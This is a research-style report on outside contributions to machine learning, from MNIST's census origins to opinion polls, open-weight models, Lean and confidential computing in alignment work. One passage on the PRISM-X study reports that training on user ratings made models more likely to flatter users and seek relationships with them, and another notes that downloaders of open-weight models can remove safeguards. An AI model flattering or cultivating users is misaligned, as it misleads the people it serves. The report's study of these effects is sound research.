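MNIST, the set of handwritten digits on which neural networks did well long before AlexNet, began with the United States census. The Census Bureau had been told for almost three decades that machines would soon read handwriting. In the late 1980s it asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to help check such claims (Wilkinson, Geist et al., 1992, *The First Census Optical Character Recognition System Conference*).

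NIST's group collected the digits by having people copy characters into boxes on a sample form, rather than taking them from real census returns. About 2,100 of the Census Bureau's field workers sent the form back. For the test, 500 high-school students filled in similar forms, some as a short class exercise. Twenty-six organisations then submitted results. About half of the systems recognised more than 95% of the digits, while a person managed about 98.5%.

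Many participants complained that the test digits were harder than the training digits. *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (Wagstaff, 2025) notes that the students had messier handwriting and that NIST had used different methods to cut the digits out of the two sets of forms. A system might have failed because it had learned badly or because it had never seen writing like the students'.

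Yann LeCun, Corinna Cortes and Christopher Burges fixed this by mixing the groups. According to *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019), they split the students' digits evenly between the training and test sets, added census workers' digits to both, and kept each writer's digits in only one set. They shrank each digit to fit a 20-by-20-pixel square and centred it in a 28-by-28-pixel one. The resulting dataset, MNIST, was ready by the summer of 1994. It had 60,000 training images and 60,000 test images, but they published only 10,000 of the test images, possibly because computers were slow at the time. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* quotes the MNIST website, which recommended the dataset to people who wanted to try methods on real data with minimal preparation.

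Yadav and Bottou later traced MNIST's images back to NIST's originals and reconstructed the 50,000 missing test digits. This let them check whether 25 years of reuse had made the published test less reliable. A network similar to LeCun's had an error rate of 0.82% on the published test digits and 1.08% on the reconstructed ones. The published test therefore slightly overstates programs' accuracy, but it still ranks them in broadly the right order.

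The best programs now get 99.87% of the published MNIST digits right, but the Census Bureau needed machines to read multi-digit numbers. MNIST left out the record of who wrote each digit, so nobody could use it to build realistic numbers in a single person's handwriting until Yadav and Bottou recovered that information. Wagstaff used the recovered information to assemble ZIP codes. Her best network misread 0.83% of single digits but got at least one digit wrong in 2.99% of the codes.

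The NIST digits are a weaker example of an outside contribution than Hansard. NIST collected them to train and test recognition systems, and its group entered four systems in the 1992 comparison. Burges, who worked at AT&T, was already on the organising committee. The digits probably weren't decisive either, because LeCun's group had trained a convolutional network on digits from the US mail in 1989, before NIST's collection was available. MNIST gave researchers a convenient way to compare methods that already existed.

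### Rules for the count

The following count is this report's own. An item qualifies if it has an identifiable maker and date and a later advance relied on it. This excludes things like calculus and the web's photographs, which are too diffuse to count as single items. The candidates are the resources in the cases described so far, an archive of protein structures, ideas that people often cite as imports from other fields, and two ideas that IBM used with Hansard.

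As before, an item counts as an idea if researchers built a learning method out of it, and as a resource if it only helped them carry out or test one.

An outsider under the strict definition, used so far, is someone who wasn't doing machine-learning research when they made the item. Under the loose definition, an outsider is someone whose profession was outside the field they changed, even if they were working on machine learning at the time.

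For a resource, "used" means the year of a well-known result that relied on it, while for an idea it means the year researchers built a learning method from it. The method usually comes before a well-known result, so the lags for ideas would be longer if they were measured the same way as those for resources.

| Resource | Makers' field | Original purpose | Made | Used | Lag in years | Conversion by |
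|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hansard on computer | Government translation | Serving a bilingual parliament | about 1971 | 1990 | 19 | IBM's speech group |
| Protein structures | Structural biology | Sharing measurements | 1971 | 2020 | 49 | DeepMind |
| WordNet | Psychology, linguistics | Testing theories of word memory | 1985 | 2012 | 27 | Li's team |
| Gaming GPU | Chip design | Video games | 1999 | 2012 | 13 | Machine-learning laboratories |
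| Wikipedia | Volunteer editing | A free encyclopedia | 2001 | 2020 | 19 | OpenAI |
| Mechanical Turk | Online retail | Hiring people for small tasks | 2005 | 2012 | 7 | Li's team |
| Reddit votes | Online discussion | Ranking links | 2005 | 2019 | 14 | OpenAI |
| CUDA | Chip design | Scientific calculation | 2006 | 2012 | 6 | Machine-learning laboratories |
| Common Crawl | Internet business | Web data for small companies | 2008 | 2020 | 12 | OpenAI |
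| NIST digits (loose only) | Measurement standards | Testing form readers for the census | 1990 | 1998 | 8 | LeCun, Cortes and Burges |

The Hansard date is an estimate, made by subtracting the tape's fourteen years from 1985. The dates for the ideas are the conventional ones, and some are debatable.

| Idea | Makers' field | Original purpose | Made | Used | Lag in years | Conversion by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
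| Thermodynamics, for diffusion models | Physics | Explaining how small particles move | 1908 | 2015 | 107 | Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues |
| Noisy channel, for translation | Communications engineering | Sending messages over bad lines | 1948 | 1990 | 42 | IBM's speech group |
| Visual-cortex models, for convolutional networks | Neurophysiology | Explaining how cats see | 1962 | 1989 | 27 | Fukushima, then LeCun's group |
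| EM algorithm, for translation | Mathematics | Estimating hidden random processes | 1972 | 1990 | 18 | IBM's speech group |
| Conditioning models, for reinforcement learning | Psychology | Explaining how animals learn | 1972 | 1988 | 16 | Sutton and Barto |
| Hopfield network | Physics | Explaining memory | 1982 | 1985 | 3 | Hinton and colleagues |
| Perceptron (loose only) | Psychology | Modelling how brains learn | 1958 | 1958 | 0 | Rosenblatt himself |
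| Backpropagation of 1986 (loose only) | Psychology, computer science | Training layered networks | 1986 | 1986 | 0 | Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams themselves |
| Statistical translation (loose only) | Speech recognition | Translating French | 1990 | 1990 | 0 | IBM's speech group itself |
| Early derivations of backpropagation (not counted) | Control engineering, numerical analysis | Planning flight paths, tracking rounding errors | 1960–1970 | none | – | Nobody |

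A *diffusion model* learns to make pictures by reversing a process that gradually turns them into noise, and its inventors took the mathematics from physics. IBM used the *noisy channel* equation for translation, treating a French sentence as an English one that was garbled in transmission. In the 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel proposed that some cells in a cat's brain detect edges in one place and pass their signals to cells that respond to the same edge over a wider area. A convolutional network's filters and pooling steps do much the same. *Reinforcement learning* trains a program by rewarding it.

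Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist, invented the *perceptron*, an early network that learned to sort inputs into two classes. Because he was building a machine that learned from examples, he counts as an outsider only under the looser of the two definitions. The same is true of David Rumelhart, a psychologist who helped to popularise backpropagation. Mitchell, in *Whether Something Works*, calls the IBM group "real outsiders" to translation, but they had been doing statistical learning on speech for years. The lag is zero in all three cases because these researchers built the learning method themselves.

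The early derivations of backpropagation met the strict definition, but they did not meet the condition that a later advance relied on them. Engineers worked out the essential calculation in the early 1960s to plan flight paths, and Seppo Linnainmaa published a general version in a 1970 thesis on rounding errors. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams appear to have derived the method independently.

### What the totals show

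| Definition of outsider | Resources | Ideas | Share that are resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 9 | 6 | 60% |
| Loose | 10 | 9 | 53% |

Outsiders supplied resources more often than ideas under both definitions, but the margin is small. If resources and ideas were equally common, a random sample of fifteen would contain nine or more resources about 30% of the time, and this sample isn't random.

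As with Shapley's rule, the result depends on how finely the items are divided. If WordNet and Mechanical Turk count as one resource, GPUs and CUDA as another, and Common Crawl, Wikipedia and Reddit votes as a third, the number of resources falls to five. If the noisy channel and the EM algorithm also count as one idea, because IBM used them together, there are five ideas and the strict count is a tie.

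The difference in lags is slightly clearer. Under the strict definition, the median lag is 14 years for resources and 22.5 for ideas, even though the rule for dating the use of ideas tends to shorten their lags. But IBM's speech recognisers used both the EM algorithm and the noisy channel before its translation systems did, so the lags for those two ideas are too long.

The totals treat every item as equally important, but the original question was about decisive contributions. There the case for resources is better, because researchers can often reinvent an idea that they haven't heard of. The history of backpropagation shows this, and so does the best-known mathematical model of conditioning, which Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972:

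$$\Delta V=\alpha\beta\,(\lambda-\textstyle\sum V)$$

Here $V$ is how strongly an animal associates a signal, such as a bell, with food. $\lambda$ depends on how much food arrives, $\sum V$ is what all the signals together led the animal to expect, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the speed of learning. The animal learns from the difference between what it expected and what it got. Two electrical engineers, Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff, had already published a rule of the same form in 1960 for adjusting a single weight in a neural network. The psychologists helped Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto think about predictions that unfold over time, but machine learning didn't depend on them for the basic equation.

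Nobody could reinvent Hansard's fourteen years of translated debates in this way. Without them, researchers would have had to find another bilingual institution or pay for the translations. The gaming GPU would also have been hard to replace, but Common Crawl and the NIST digits would have been much easier.

### Biases in the sample

Resources are easier to notice and date than ideas. WordNet has a name, a list of funders and a version that anyone can download. The physics behind diffusion models has no clear starting point. The table uses 1908, when Paul Langevin published his equation for the motion of a particle under random collisions. But the inventors of diffusion models also drew on a result that Christopher Jarzynski published in 1997. Counting from that result would give a lag of 18 years instead of 107. A resource's makers can also be overlooked. The Walrus points out that IBM's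 paper didn't mention the civil servants who had translated the debates.

People also tend to forget that a successful idea came from outside, because the field absorbs both the idea and the person who had it. Hopfield and Hinton shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, and few people now think of that work as borrowed from physics and psychology. George Miller, by contrast, remained a psychologist even though many researchers used his dictionary. This bias alone could change the result of the count. Markov chains, dynamic programming and a sampling method that physicists devised in 1953 are used throughout machine learning, and all came from people who were working on something else. Adding those three would make the strict total nine to nine. Some resources may be missing from the count too, but ideas that have become ordinary mathematics are probably the larger group.

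Works in Progress' *The genius of the amateur* makes a more direct case for outside ideas, arguing that specialists grow attached to their theories while outsiders notice anomalies and bring methods from other fields. Among about 200 winners of five prizes in computing and neuroscience, it identifies 18 whose citations connected AI with brain science. Of these, 14 had at least partly interdisciplinary training. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who win prizes for connecting two fields are likely to have studied both.

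The same article has better evidence from InnoCentive, a website where companies post research problems for anyone to solve. Between 2001 and 2004, 26 companies posted 166 problems that they had failed to solve, and outsiders solved 30% of them within six months. Solvers were more likely to succeed the further their expertise was from the problem's field, though this doesn't prove that distance helps, because people choose which problems to attempt. The results show that outsiders can supply useful ideas when insiders have already defined a problem and can recognise a solution.

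Insiders did the conversion for every resource in the table and for all six ideas in the strict count. Canada's translators didn't build a translation program, for example, and Hubel and Wiesel didn't build a network. This is a reason to be modest about what outsiders achieved on their own, but not to give them less credit for resources than for ideas.

Finally, the count leaves out resources that came to nothing. IBM's search for text gives an idea of how many there are. The speech group wanted natural English with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. They tried IBM's manuals, then the Voice of America's broadcasts in simplified English, then children's books that they paid typists to copy, but each time the vocabulary was too large. Their fourth attempt, with patents on lasers, succeeded. Even a resource that becomes famous may go mostly unused. The full collection that NIST (1995) published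 holds over 800,000 images of characters, and MNIST used 70,000.

Ideas also fail, so these omissions may not change the ratio of resources to ideas. But failed ideas often survive in published papers, while few people write about a collection of text they rejected. The count also doesn't measure how likely a new resource is to be useful.

### Whether machine learning is unusual

The physicist Freeman Dyson thought that new tools had opened up new directions in science as a whole more often than new concepts had. According to Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Microwaves, magnetism and machine grease*, he credited the historian Peter Galison with the best account of this view. The article contrasts it with the view of Thomas Kuhn, who is famous for writing about revolutions in ideas. Galison applied the argument to relativity, since Einstein's thought experiments relied on clocks. That example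 stretches the argument, because thinking about a clock is different from measuring something with one.

Alexander Krauss, a researcher at the London School of Economics, has tested the view on a much larger set of cases. *Redefining the scientific method* (Krauss, 2024) finds that a quarter of major discoveries since 1900 did not use all three of observation, experiment and hypothesis testing, but that every major discovery required sophisticated methods or instruments. This supports the case for resources less than it seems to, because his category includes statistical methods as well as particle accelerators. It would cover both the EM algorithm, which is an idea, and the gaming GPU, which is a resource. And if every discovery needed some tool, the finding can't show whether a lack of tools had been holding discoveries back.

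*Predictable serendipity*, another of his studies, covers over 750 major discoveries and concludes that those attributed to luck came from the first use of a powerful new tool. For example, an improved microscope revealed cells. If a discovery follows soon after the tool, the tool was plausibly what researchers had lacked. Machine learning fits this pattern only in part, because AlexNet came three years after ImageNet but 27 years after work on WordNet began.

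Neither study settles whether outsiders are more likely to bring tools, since a new instrument can come from within a field. The examples in Works in Progress are mixed. Alfred Wegener, a meteorologist, brought geologists the idea that continents move. The article presents two other outsiders as people with fresh perspectives, but they also contributed instruments. The draper who first saw bacteria used lenses he had made himself, and Eric Betzig, who had quit his research job, helped build a new kind of microscope in a colleague's living room.

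Machine learning still takes both resources and ideas from other subjects. In *Application-Driven Innovation in Machine Learning*, Rolnick, Aspuru-Guzik and colleagues (2024) give the example of iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife pictures that came from biodiversity research and became a popular test for learning about rare categories. They also describe the Fourier Neural Operator, a type of network that researchers developed for the equations of fluid flow and others now use to predict the properties of materials. Machine-learning researchers did much of this work, so it doesn't add to the strict count, but it suggests that practical problems can lead to new methods as well as new data.

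Machine learning seems unusual in how much it can do with the by-products of other work. Physicists who need a particle accelerator have to get somebody to build one, and the draper Antonie van Leeuwenhoek had to grind his own lenses. A learning program can use almost any large record of what people have written, translated or photographed, and other people have already made many such records for their own reasons.

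## Outside resources already used in alignment research

Alignment researchers also use resources that other people made for other purposes, including opinion polls, commercial language models, a library of machine-checked mathematics and a security feature of cloud servers. An outsider here is someone who wasn't working on alignment, so a company that trains language models can be an outsider even though it is central to machine learning.

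### Opinion polls as tests

Developers who want a model to do what its users intend find that users disagree with one another. Pollsters have measured this kind of disagreement for decades. The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American organisation, polls the public to inform debate about politics and society. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) turned 15 of its polls into a test called OpinionQA. The test has 1,498 multiple-choice questions, with answers from the American public and from 60 groups within it, such as Democrats or people over 65. This took little work because experts had already chosen the topics and written the questions and answer options.

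To test a model, a program shows it a question with lettered options and reads off the probability of each letter as the next token. The program sets aside the option of refusing to answer and rescales the other probabilities so that they add up to 100%. It then compares them with the shares of people who chose each option:

$$\text{score}=1-\frac{W}{N-1}$$

Here $N$ is the number of options and $W$ is the *Wasserstein distance*, the least movement needed to turn one set of shares into the other. Moving everybody by one option counts as 1. The final score is the average over all questions.

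Suppose that 40% of people answer "a great deal", 30% "a fair amount", 20% "not much" and 10% "not at all", while a model is certain of "a fair amount". To match the model, 40% of the people would have to move one step, another 20% one step, and 10% two steps. The distance is 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.8, and the score is 1 − 0.8/3 = 0.73. Other models would score as follows:

| Model's answers | Distance | Score |
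|---|---|---|
| Same shares as the people | 0 | 1.00 |
| 25% for each option | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| Always "a fair amount" | 0.8 | 0.73 |
| Always "not at all" | 2.0 | 0.33 |

A model that spreads its answers evenly does better here than one that always picks a common answer. That makes sense if the aim is to reflect a range of opinion, but it also means a model can score well without understanding the question. This may partly explain why, in 2023, one of OpenAI's weakest models, ada, scored 0.82 when compared with political moderates, while text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had tuned on human ratings, scored only 0.71. The tuned model typically put over 99% of its probability on a single option.

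Santurkar and colleagues found that each of the nine models they tested was further from overall public opinion than any of the 60 groups was. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group brought its answers only modestly closer to that group's. These models are now obsolete, but researchers still use the method.

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, extended the approach to other countries. Their test, GlobalOpinionQA, combines 2,203 questions from Pew's global polls with 353 from the World Values Survey, which social scientists have run since 1981 to track changes in people's values. They compared one Anthropic model's answers with each country's, using a distance that ignores the order of the answer options. The model's answers were most like those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia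 and parts of Europe and South America. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, whereas 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose it.

When told to answer as a Russian, the model gave something of a caricature. It called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable with a probability of 74%, a view held by about 31% of actual Russians.

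### What the polls show about newer models

The Western tilt has persisted. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, compared models with people in 66 countries on 144 questions from the World Values Survey. GPT-5 had the highest average score, 0.86. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, scored 0.90 for the United States and 0.79 for Egypt, and it didn't match China especially well. (The team asked the models to state percentages instead of reading off token probabilities, so the scores aren't comparable with those from 2023.)

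Asking in a country's own language improved the match in over 82% of 240 comparisons. Durmus and colleagues had found no such benefit, but they tested one model in three languages and had that model translate the questions. Liu's team took most of its translations from the survey's own questionnaires, which is another advantage of using a survey that professionals had made for fieldwork.

How researchers phrase the request also matters a good deal. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) asked four models 101 questions from the World Values Survey in four ways. The table shows how much closer each version brought the models' answers to those of the country's people, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with asking in English without naming a country. A negative number means the answers moved further away.

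| Version of the question | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the local language only | −0.005 | −0.010 | 0.012 | −0.034 |
| "The user is from this country" | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.038 | −0.007 |
| "Answer as a person from this country" | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| "Predict how a person from this country would answer" | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.034 |

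Three of the four models came closest to the survey answers when asked to predict them. They evidently have more information about a country's opinions than they use when they play someone from that country or talk to a user from there. But the improvements are small. GPT-5.4's distance from the survey answers fell only from 0.34 to 0.27. Part of the remaining distance is unavoidable, because each model gave a single answer and people in any country disagree.

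Other researchers doubt that the tests measure a stable property of a model. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell gave five models 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA and changed only the format, for example by reversing the order of the options. The answers often shifted by more than the typical difference between countries. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026), Nguyen and Ahmad repeated ten survey questions with different wordings and random seeds, then compared the resulting variation with the spread between twelve models. The variation was larger in 49 of 117 cases (42%).

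That figure probably makes the problem sound worse than it is. Nguyen and Ahmad added the two kinds of noise, which gives a larger total than the usual formula for independent errors. The spread between models will also be small if the models mostly agree. Nguyen and Ahmad's result shows that these questions often can't be used to tell one model from another. This is a serious problem for ranking models by culture, but less of a problem for the finding that nearly all of them lean the same way.

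A model can also match a population's average opinion while making large errors about groups within it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives the example of two equally large groups, where 80% of one and 20% of the other prefer option A. A model that swaps the two groups' opinions still matches the overall figure of 50% exactly.

### From test to training data

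Santurkar and colleagues offered OpinionQA as a probe and "not as a benchmark that should be indiscriminately optimized". They noted that matching a population's views may mean matching its prejudices. By 2026, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* described both datasets as widely used benchmarks, and researchers had begun to train models on survey answers. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) reports that such training brought models' answers 32% to 46% closer to those of American groups than the best earlier methods did. It was meant to help pollsters predict opinion, not to change how an assistant behaves.

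In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) wanted to change an assistant's behaviour, which required much more conversion of the source data. They started from the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey with a European one and covers 156,658 people in 92 countries. They kept the questions about what people ought to do and picked 100 respondents from each of 20 countries. They then used language models to turn each person's answers into everyday dilemmas, each with one reply that fitted the person's values and one that didn't, producing about 500,000 examples.

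A simple classifier choosing among five countries could identify a respondent's country 89% of the time from the original answers and 78% of the time from the converted examples, so the conversion preserved most of the national differences. Agarwal's team then trained separate versions of a small Llama model for the five countries. This reduced the error by up to 27.7% on a test derived from a different survey, which polled managers. A language model graded that test, but 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan also judged the trained models' answers more typical of their countries. They saw only the prompts on which the models differed most, so the improvement would be less obvious in ordinary use.

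Researchers have used polls, at almost no cost, as a human standard for questions that have no right answer. Any effect on the models that companies release is harder to see, since tests in 2025 and 2026 still found the tilt that Durmus's team found in 2023.

### Open-weight models

Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and other companies let anyone download the weights of some of their language models. They built these models as commercial products and have business reasons for giving some away, such as encouraging other firms to build on them. Few universities could afford to develop similar models, since the leading ones cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

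Much of *interpretability*, the study of a model's internal workings, depends on openly released model weights. In a typical experiment, a researcher records the outputs of a network's units while it processes a prompt, then changes some of them to see whether the answer changes. A company's online service usually returns only text, and sometimes a few probabilities, which is not enough for such an experiment. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) concludes that open weights are sufficient for many interpretability questions but not all. To find out how training data shaped a model, researchers may also need that data or copies of the weights saved during training, which companies seldom release.

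Alignment researchers also need weights in order to change them. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested whether people prefer a model that someone has trained on their own past ratings. They started from the open-weight Llama 3.1, in its version with 8 billion weights, and used a common method called *direct preference optimisation*. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred answer $y_1$ and a rejected answer $y_2$, training reduces the error

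$$E=-\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_1\mid x)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_2\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the probability of an answer under the original model, $\pi$ is its probability under the model in training, and $\beta$ controls how far the two models may diverge. $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the error is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the other answer, then with $\beta=1$ the bracket is $\ln 4$, $\sigma$ is 0.8 and the error falls to 0.22.

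For the personal version, the team also trained a short series of numbers for each user and fed it into the network before the conversation. A text-only interface cannot accept this input.

The team invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated models two years earlier. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which. People preferred both trained models to the original Llama and to a model given only a written description of the user. But training on a person's own ratings gave only a slight advantage over training on everyone's. Both kinds of training also made the models more likely to flatter the user and seek a relationship with them. People rewarded this behavior in sessions that averaged 52 minutes, but it may not be good for them over several years.

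Results from a small open model may not hold for the most capable systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones, so the gap is not very wide for groups that can afford to run the largest open models. Closed developers also often adopt techniques that others worked out on open models, as the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes in an update. The access that alignment researchers need also makes misuse hard to prevent, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards, and many people have.

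### Proof assistants

A *proof assistant* is a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. The computer scientist Leonardo de Moura started one called Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013. Hundreds of contributors, many of them mathematicians, have since built Mathlib, a free library of definitions and theorems for Lean. They wanted to make mathematics more reliable and easier to build on, and *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) describes Lean itself as having nothing to do with AI. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) says Lean is now central to work on AI-written proofs, partly because Mathlib keeps so much mathematics in one consistent library.

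Proof checking is attractive for alignment because it lets people use an AI system's answer without trusting the system. *EconCSLib* (2026), which describes an AI-written library for research on economics and computation, explains how to divide the work. A person reads the formal statement of a theorem and confirms that it has the intended meaning. The AI system then writes the proof, which may run to hundreds of thousands of lines. Nobody has to read it, because Lean accepts a proof only if every step is valid.

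The same method works for software, though such proofs used to take a lot of work. The makers of the operating-system core seL4 spent over 20 person-years on its proof and wrote about 480,000 lines of specification and proof in Isabelle, another proof assistant. In a DARPA programme, a drone running seL4 withstood six weeks of attacks by expert hackers. *CSLib* (2026) presents a Lean library for computer science and argues that formal proofs could protect people from errors in the growing share of code that AI systems write. If AI systems also write the proofs, far more software could have this kind of guarantee.

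But a proof covers only what somebody formally stated. Suppose a programmer asks for a program that sorts a list of numbers, but requires only that each number in the output be at least as large as the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and Lean will accept a correct proof that it does. The programmer forgot to add that the output must contain the same numbers as the input.

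People who formalise research with AI now work hard to catch such mismatches. *GenLimitLib* (2026), a library for one branch of learning theory, has 52 modules and two levels of audit. One compares the assumptions and conclusions of each formal theorem with those in the original paper, and the other also compares the algorithms. The instructions for the AI system in *AIProver* (2026) list three mistakes that cause most failures, including formalising the short description of a concept instead of the concept itself. ImageNet's workers had a similar difficulty with WordNet's glosses.

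Lean has changed how AI systems do mathematics more than it has changed alignment research. Nobody has a formal statement of "do what the user intends" for Lean to check, and a proof that a program sorts correctly is no evidence about what the model that wrote the program will do next.

### Confidential computing

Chip makers developed *confidential computing* for companies that rent cloud servers but don't want the server's owner to read their data. The processor encrypts its memory with keys that the server's owner never holds. When it loads a program, it records a fingerprint of the software in a report and signs the report with a key built into the chip. The company checks the signature and the fingerprint, a step called *attestation*, and sends its data only if both are right.

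Nvidia has extended this protection to its GPUs. The protection slows a Llama model with 8 billion weights by less than 7% and one with 70 billion hardly at all, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026).

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) discusses using confidential computing to check whether countries keep to limits on AI development. An inspector needs to know what a data centre's chips have been running, but the owner doesn't want to reveal valuable weights or training data. In principle, the two sides could agree on a checking program, and the chip could then certify that this program ran on the real data while revealing only the result. In a more limited pilot, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, worked with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined to run safety evaluations using confidential computing.

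No such agreement relies on these chips yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) concluded that the technology needed more research before inspectors could depend on it, mainly because the protection didn't extend across several GPUs, whereas training a leading model takes hundreds or thousands. That is already partly out of date, since *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (August 2026) describes a system that also encrypts the links between GPUs. Protecting one such system is still far from certifying everything that happened in a training run across a whole data centre.

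Confidential computing was designed for cloud customers, who generally trust the chip maker and worry about the server's owner. A government checking a rival's data centre may not trust an American chip maker either, and the rival has physical possession of the chips and a strong motive to tamper with them. Attestation also can't reveal undeclared chips. Confidential computing should therefore be treated as one part of an inspection system that would also need safeguards such as tamper-proof enclosures.

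### Resources built for alignment

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records which answers people want from a chatbot, which polls about issues such as abortion or immigration don't measure. In late 2023, 1,500 people born in 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 models and rated the answers from "terrible" to "perfect". They also described their values and how they thought an AI system should behave. The task took 70 minutes on average and paid £9 an hour, so paying all the participants cost only about £16,000, not counting fees and the researchers' own time. Everyone in the sample spoke English, and white, Western and educated people were overrepresented.

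PRISM also had a less visible weakness. People can only choose among the answers they are offered, and models' answers are very similar. Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta identified this problem in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). They surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that the English answers of 21 models matched only 41% of people's preferences. A set of four answers from one model contained one with traditional values just 15% of the time. When they asked the model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values", this rose to 60%. They used this technique to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons.

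Even this purpose-built dataset relied on by-products. Zhang's team took its main measures of how values differ from research on the World Values Survey. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) notes that all the answers people compared came from one open-weight model, Llama 3.3.

Several shared tools also depend on such by-products. The National Deep Inference Fabric, which has US government funding, lets researchers run experiments on the internals of large models without owning the hardware. Neuronpedia is a website for exploring features researchers have found inside models. Both need models whose weights they can use freely. Public compute grants, such as those of the US National AI Research Resource pilot, mostly pay for GPU time. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's free software for testing language models, depends less on by-products because it also works with closed models.

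### Whether any has been decisive

No outside resource has clearly made an advance in alignment happen years earlier, and such an advance would be hard to recognise without an agreed measure of alignment. Polls have been convenient, but Zhang's team showed that a company can commission its own survey. Lean would be much harder to replace because hundreds of people spent years building its library, Mathlib, but so far Lean has mainly helped with mathematics and software. Confidential computing has not yet moved beyond pilots.

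Of the outside resources already used in alignment research, open-weight models come closest to having been decisive. They probably were decisive for research at universities, much as gaming GPUs were for Krizhevsky's team in Toronto. Without them, university researchers would have had to study much weaker models, such as those that EleutherAI and similar groups could afford to train. The case is weaker for the field as a whole, because the companies with the most capable models never needed anyone else's weights and would have continued interpretability research on their own models. But without open weights, few people outside those companies could have checked the results or tried other methods.

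## What an equivalent of ImageNet for alignment would need

Protein structure prediction is a better guide than ImageNet to what a decisive resource for alignment might look like, because people outside machine learning supplied both its data and its test.

### Protein structures and a blind contest

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can measure the shape, for example by firing X-rays at protein crystals, but this can take months or years. In 1971 they set up the Protein Data Bank, a shared archive of measured structures, which began with seven entries and had about 170,000 by 2020. At a commonly quoted $100,000 per structure, that represents about $17 billion of work. Public research funders paid for most of it because they wanted to understand the proteins. Journals and funders came to require researchers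 to deposit their structures, and anyone could download them.

John Moult and other computational biologists added the test in 1994 with CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), a contest held every two years. Laboratories that have measured a protein's structure, or are about to, give the organisers its chain of amino acids before publishing the shape, so nobody can train on the answers. Teams submit predictions, and independent assessors compare these with the measurements.

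The main score is the global distance test:

$$\text{GDT}=\frac{P_1+P_2+P_4+P_8}{4}$$

Here $P_d$ is the percentage of amino acids whose predicted position is within $d$ ångströms of the measured one, after a program has laid the predicted shape over the measured shape. An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre, roughly the size of an atom. If 50% of the amino acids are within one ångström, 70% within two, 90% within four and all within eight, the score is 77.5. The organisers regard a score of about 90 as comparable with a laboratory measurement.

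From 2006 to 2016, the best team's median score was around 40 or lower on the hardest proteins, those with no related protein of known structure to use as a template. DeepMind's first AlphaFold scored just under 60 on these in 2018. The second version, a largely new design, scored 87 on the hardest proteins in 2020 and 92.4 across all the proteins in the test.

AlphaFold learned from the structures in the Protein Data Bank. It also used public databases of amino-acid chains from many species, since two amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together over evolution. The Protein Data Bank was surely decisive, because no AI company would have spent $17 billion determining protein structures. CASP was less clearly decisive, because DeepMind could have held back some structures and tested AlphaFold on them itself, though biologists would have had less reason to believe the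 result.

### Four conditions

This case and the earlier ones have four things in common: a method that can use the resource, an agreed measure of success, someone else paying for the scale, and open access.

| Condition | ImageNet | Web text for GPT-3 | Protein structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method waiting | Yes, convolutional networks | No, the transformer came nine years after the first crawls | Partly, DeepMind had to design a new network |
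| Agreed measure | Share of images labelled correctly | Error in predicting the next token | Distance from the measured shape |
| Someone else pays | Partly, Li's lab paid for the labelling | Yes, the people who wrote the pages and Elbaz | Yes, public research funders |
| Open access | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These conditions come from successes, so we can't tell from them how often a resource meets all four and still produces no advance. Not all of them are strictly necessary, either. IBM got its tape of Hansard from an unknown sender, not through open access, and Common Crawl existed for years before there was a suitable method. But every case had an agreed measure by the time of its advance, and alignment has the most trouble meeting this condition.

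### Methods that were already there

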